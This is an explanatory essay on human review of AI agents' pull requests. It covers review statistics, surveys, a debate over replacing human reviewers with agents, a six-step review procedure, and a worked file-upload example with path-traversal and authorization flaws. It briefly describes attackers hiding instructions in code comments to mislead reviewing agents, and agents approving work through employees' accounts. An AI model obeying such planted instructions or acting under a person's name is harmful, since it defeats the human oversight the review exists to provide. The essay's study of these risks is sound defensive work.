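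About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. The last row of the table, calculated from the published totals, leaves out these commands, as well as messages to other automated systems. Without them, agents' requests received about 40% fewer human comments each than people's. The remaining comments include remarks such as "looks good to me", so the amount of actual criticism was smaller still.

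These records can both undercount and overcount human review. If a reviewer reads the code carefully and approves it without commenting, that counts as no review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents worked through employees' accounts, so an approval under a person's name does not necessarily mean that the person looked at the code. Duma and colleagues also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

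Other repository data suggest that people put more work into reviewing AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when an AI had written the code. They may have reviewed the code more closely, or the code may have been worse.

### What reviewers say they do

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 61.1% of the 239 practitioners said they required more evidence before approving AI-authored pull requests than human-authored ones, and about 28% said they required the same amount. The most common reason to approve human-authored code was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). Only 24% gave that reason for AI-authored code, and 55% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* seems to draw on the same 239 people, so its results are not independent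 confirmation.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 51% reported difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code, and 55% reported difficulty reviewing large or multi-file changes. Only 2% said they generally did not find it challenging to review agents' code, and 69% said that reading line by line could not keep pace with the agents.

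Among people who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. These actions may leave no trace in the pull request, so even a thorough code review can miss them.

Duma and colleagues found fewer human comments on agents' pull requests, though one would expect more if most reviewers demand more evidence from agents. The discrepancy may be partly because running code and thinking through cases leave no record. The survey respondents also chose to answer questions about reviewing AI-generated code, so they probably care more about it than most reviewers do.

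People also describe their reviews more favourably when a question suggests what to look for, as the answers about security in Braz and Bacchelli's survey showed. Reviewers' claim that they demand more evidence therefore probably reflects what they think they should do. Many of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed admitted that their reviews fell short of this.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

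Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over the review of routine changes. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law holds a named person responsible. His argument has three parts:

- Agents can do everything that review is for, including finding defects, enforcing conventions and spreading knowledge.
- Human review of agents' code gives little real assurance, because checking plausible code takes so much effort that approval becomes a formality. As agents produce more code, the queue grows and the reviews get worse.
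- The number of faults that only a person would catch keeps shrinking, while the cost of human review stays the same.

Most of his evidence for agents' general ability is about writing fixes, which is a different skill from judging them. Results on CRBugBench support his position better. Claude Opus 5 found about 72% of the known bugs there, although a tool that misses 28% can't completely replace other forms of review. His claim about knowledge is weaker. An agent can explain a change to anyone who asks, but in the comprehension experiments, people who delegated their coding learned less, and asking for explanations didn't reliably help.

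The claim that human review provides no genuine assurance is too strong, because reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues found many vulnerabilities, especially after a short instruction to look for them. But Monperrus is probably right that mandatory review of everything becomes a formality when volume is high enough. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that people "want an approval, they don't want a review".

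Giving reviewers AI tools doesn't seem to remove the bottleneck. At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet reviewers who used AI had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use it. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites research in which agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects, but not with better reviews.

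Adding an AI reviewer may increase the amount of code to review. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, pull requests from people rose by about 8% and those from bots by about 5%. The increase from people faded after an initial spike, while bots' pull requests kept growing in number and size. This supports the complaint that combining human and AI review doesn't scale, but not the conclusion that removing people would be safe.

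A rough calculation helps to show when human review is worth its cost. The number of additional faults that a person catches per review is

share of requests with a serious fault × share of those the tool misses × share of the tool's misses that the person catches

Suppose that one pull request in ten has a serious fault. Using the CRBugBench figures for the other two terms gives 0.10 × 0.28 × 0.36, or about 0.01, so a person would catch about one additional fault per 100 reviews. At half an hour per review, finding each of these faults takes about 50 hours. That is far too long to spend on finding a misaligned button, but worth spending to find a leak of customers' records.

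The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the calculation ignores other benefits of review, such as learning the code. Still, it supports Monperrus's position on minor changes and the case for keeping human reviewers where a mistake would do serious harm.

Much then depends on who decides which changes are risky. Monperrus proposes bringing in a person when an agent reports uncertainty or a change crosses a set threshold. But an agent that overlooks a missing permission check won't report uncertainty about it. Fixed rules seem safer, such as requiring a person to review any change that affects logins, permissions, payments or uploaded files. No experiment has tested such rules.

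An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code, and Monperrus concedes there is no complete defence against this. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring agreement between several agents, preferably running on different models. This would help only where the agents make different mistakes, and in the Selenium case in CRBugBench every model accepted the same misleading comment.

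In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. Their main concern is companies that use AI to build more advanced AI. They propose that independent auditors select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, development of that work would stop until somebody could.

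The experiments on comprehension give them good reason to worry, but no one has tested whether such audits would reduce faults. Their proposal resembles Monperrus's in that neither requires anyone to read every line. He relies on people to recognise which changes need judgement, and people who no longer understand the system will be bad at that.

Few others want to abolish human review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) found that, of 44 documents that took a position on the future of pull requests, one favored dropping both pull requests and human review, and 12 favored restricting who may submit requests. Newman and colleagues report that in practice, the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review the code, whereas the Debian project requires human review. *Who Approved This?* reports that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull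 request but do not approve any.

### A procedure for the changes that matter

Pull requests need a careful human review when a fault would have serious consequences. The following six steps draw on the experiments, but nobody has tested them together. Deciding which pull requests get all six steps is purely a matter of judgement.

1. **Limit the size and complexity of the request.** In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, developers accepted wrong fixes more often when the code was complex. They judged a single proposed fix, so the result applies only indirectly to a request covering 20 files. No experiment supports a particular limit on the number of lines. Splitting has a cost too, because a fault may lie in how two harmless-looking parts work together.

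2. **Name an owner who can explain the change.** Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more. That is distant evidence, and no experiment has tested ownership of agents' code. Practitioners do want it: 29% of those surveyed by Rahman and colleagues named unclear ownership as a main reason to pause the review of an AI-authored request, compared with 15% for a human-authored one. The owner should also review the request before anyone else does. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers chose this more often than any other measure as one of the two most helpful, though their opinion is not evidence that it reduces faults.

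3. **Write down what the code must do before reading the agent's account of it.** Vague comments made people worse at judging assertions than exact ones did, and experienced reviewers compare a change with the solution they expected. Both findings suggest that reviewers benefit from having expectations of their own. Doing this before reading the description is a matter of judgement, because no experiment has varied the order.

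4. **Read the code with an explicit question about security.** This step has the best support. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, a few sentences of instruction raised the detection rate more than fourfold. Their participants reviewed a code change, as a reviewer of an agent's request would. But people had written the code, and reviewers may start to ignore an instruction that they see every day.

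5. **Run the code, including with inputs that the tests leave out.** In a small experiment, people who could watch values change as the code ran made fewer mistakes. They were mostly students choosing between short suggestions. In the experiment by Fulton and colleagues, programmers who repaired the code and could run its tests found a narrower set of vulnerabilities than those who only read it, which is some reason to read before running.

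6. **Open the automated comments last.** Developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly looked where it had pointed. Tufano and colleagues recommend the delay but didn't test it, so this step rests on judgement.

At 24 minutes per pull request, nobody could do all these checks on every one. A team would have to check minor changes less thoroughly or assign more hours to review.

### An upload feature, step by step

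Suppose a developer named Jonas asks an agent to let customers attach files on his company's project management website. The agent submits a pull request that changes 900 lines in 23 files and describes it as "secure file uploads with full validation". All tests pass.

The reviewer, Amina, first asks for a smaller pull request. About half the changes reorganise a settings page and have nothing to do with uploads. Another part creates preview images, which can wait. The remaining 160 lines cover storing and downloading files. Jonas is the owner, so he reads them himself and explains to Amina where the files go and who can open them.

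Before opening the description, Amina writes down what the feature must do:

- Only members of a project can add files to it or download them.
- The site accepts PDF and PNG files of up to 5 MB.
- Nobody can write outside the project's own folder.

She then reads the code and asks what a dishonest customer could do with it. The central function looks like this:

```python
@app.post("/projects/<int:project_id>/files")
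@login_required
def upload(project_id):
    file = request.files["file"]
    if not file.filename.lower().endswith((".pdf", ".png")):
        return "File type not allowed", 400
    path = os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, str(project_id), file.filename)
    file.save(path)
    return "Saved", 201
```

The code checks that the user has logged in, but not that the user belongs to the project. Any customer can therefore add files to any other customer's project by changing the project number in the URL. The agent's tests missed this because the only user in them was a project member. Amina notices it because membership is on her list and nothing in the function checks it.

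The file name is also a problem, because it comes from the user. A user who uploads to project 7 under the name `../12/contract.pdf` would write into the folder for project 12, and the name passes the check because it ends in `.pdf`. This is much the same mistake as in the Stanford file task.

Amina runs the feature and confirms both faults, the first with an account from outside the project and the second with a request containing the altered name. She also uploads two different files called `invoice.pdf`, and the second replaces the first without warning. Her list did not cover duplicate names, so she would not have found this fault by comparing the code with it.

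She opens the automated review only now. It has four comments. One is about the file name problem, which she already knows about. Another wrongly flags a missing login requirement in the function. The third suggests a different variable name. The last points out that nothing enforces the 5 MB limit, which she had overlooked even though it was on her own list.

Jonas has the agent add a size limit and make these changes:

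```python
if not is_member(current_user, project_id):
    return "Not found", 404

extension = os.path.splitext(file.filename)[1].lower()
stored_name = uuid4().hex + extension
path = os.path.join(UPLOAD_DIR, str(project_id), stored_name)
```

The site now chooses a random name for each stored file, so an upload can't be written outside the folder or accidentally replace another file. Amina repeats her three tests, tries a 6 MB file, and asks Jonas to add all four cases to the project's tests. She also confirms that the download function has its own membership check, since the new one protects only uploads.

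The procedure is well suited to finding the faults in this example, so the example illustrates the steps but doesn't test them. A reviewer who had never heard of `../` could follow every step and still approve the code, unless the automated review caught the problem. Amina might also have accepted a file that isn't really a PDF, because the code checks only the file's name, not its contents. Whether that matters depends on what the site later does with the file, which Jonas should be able to explain.
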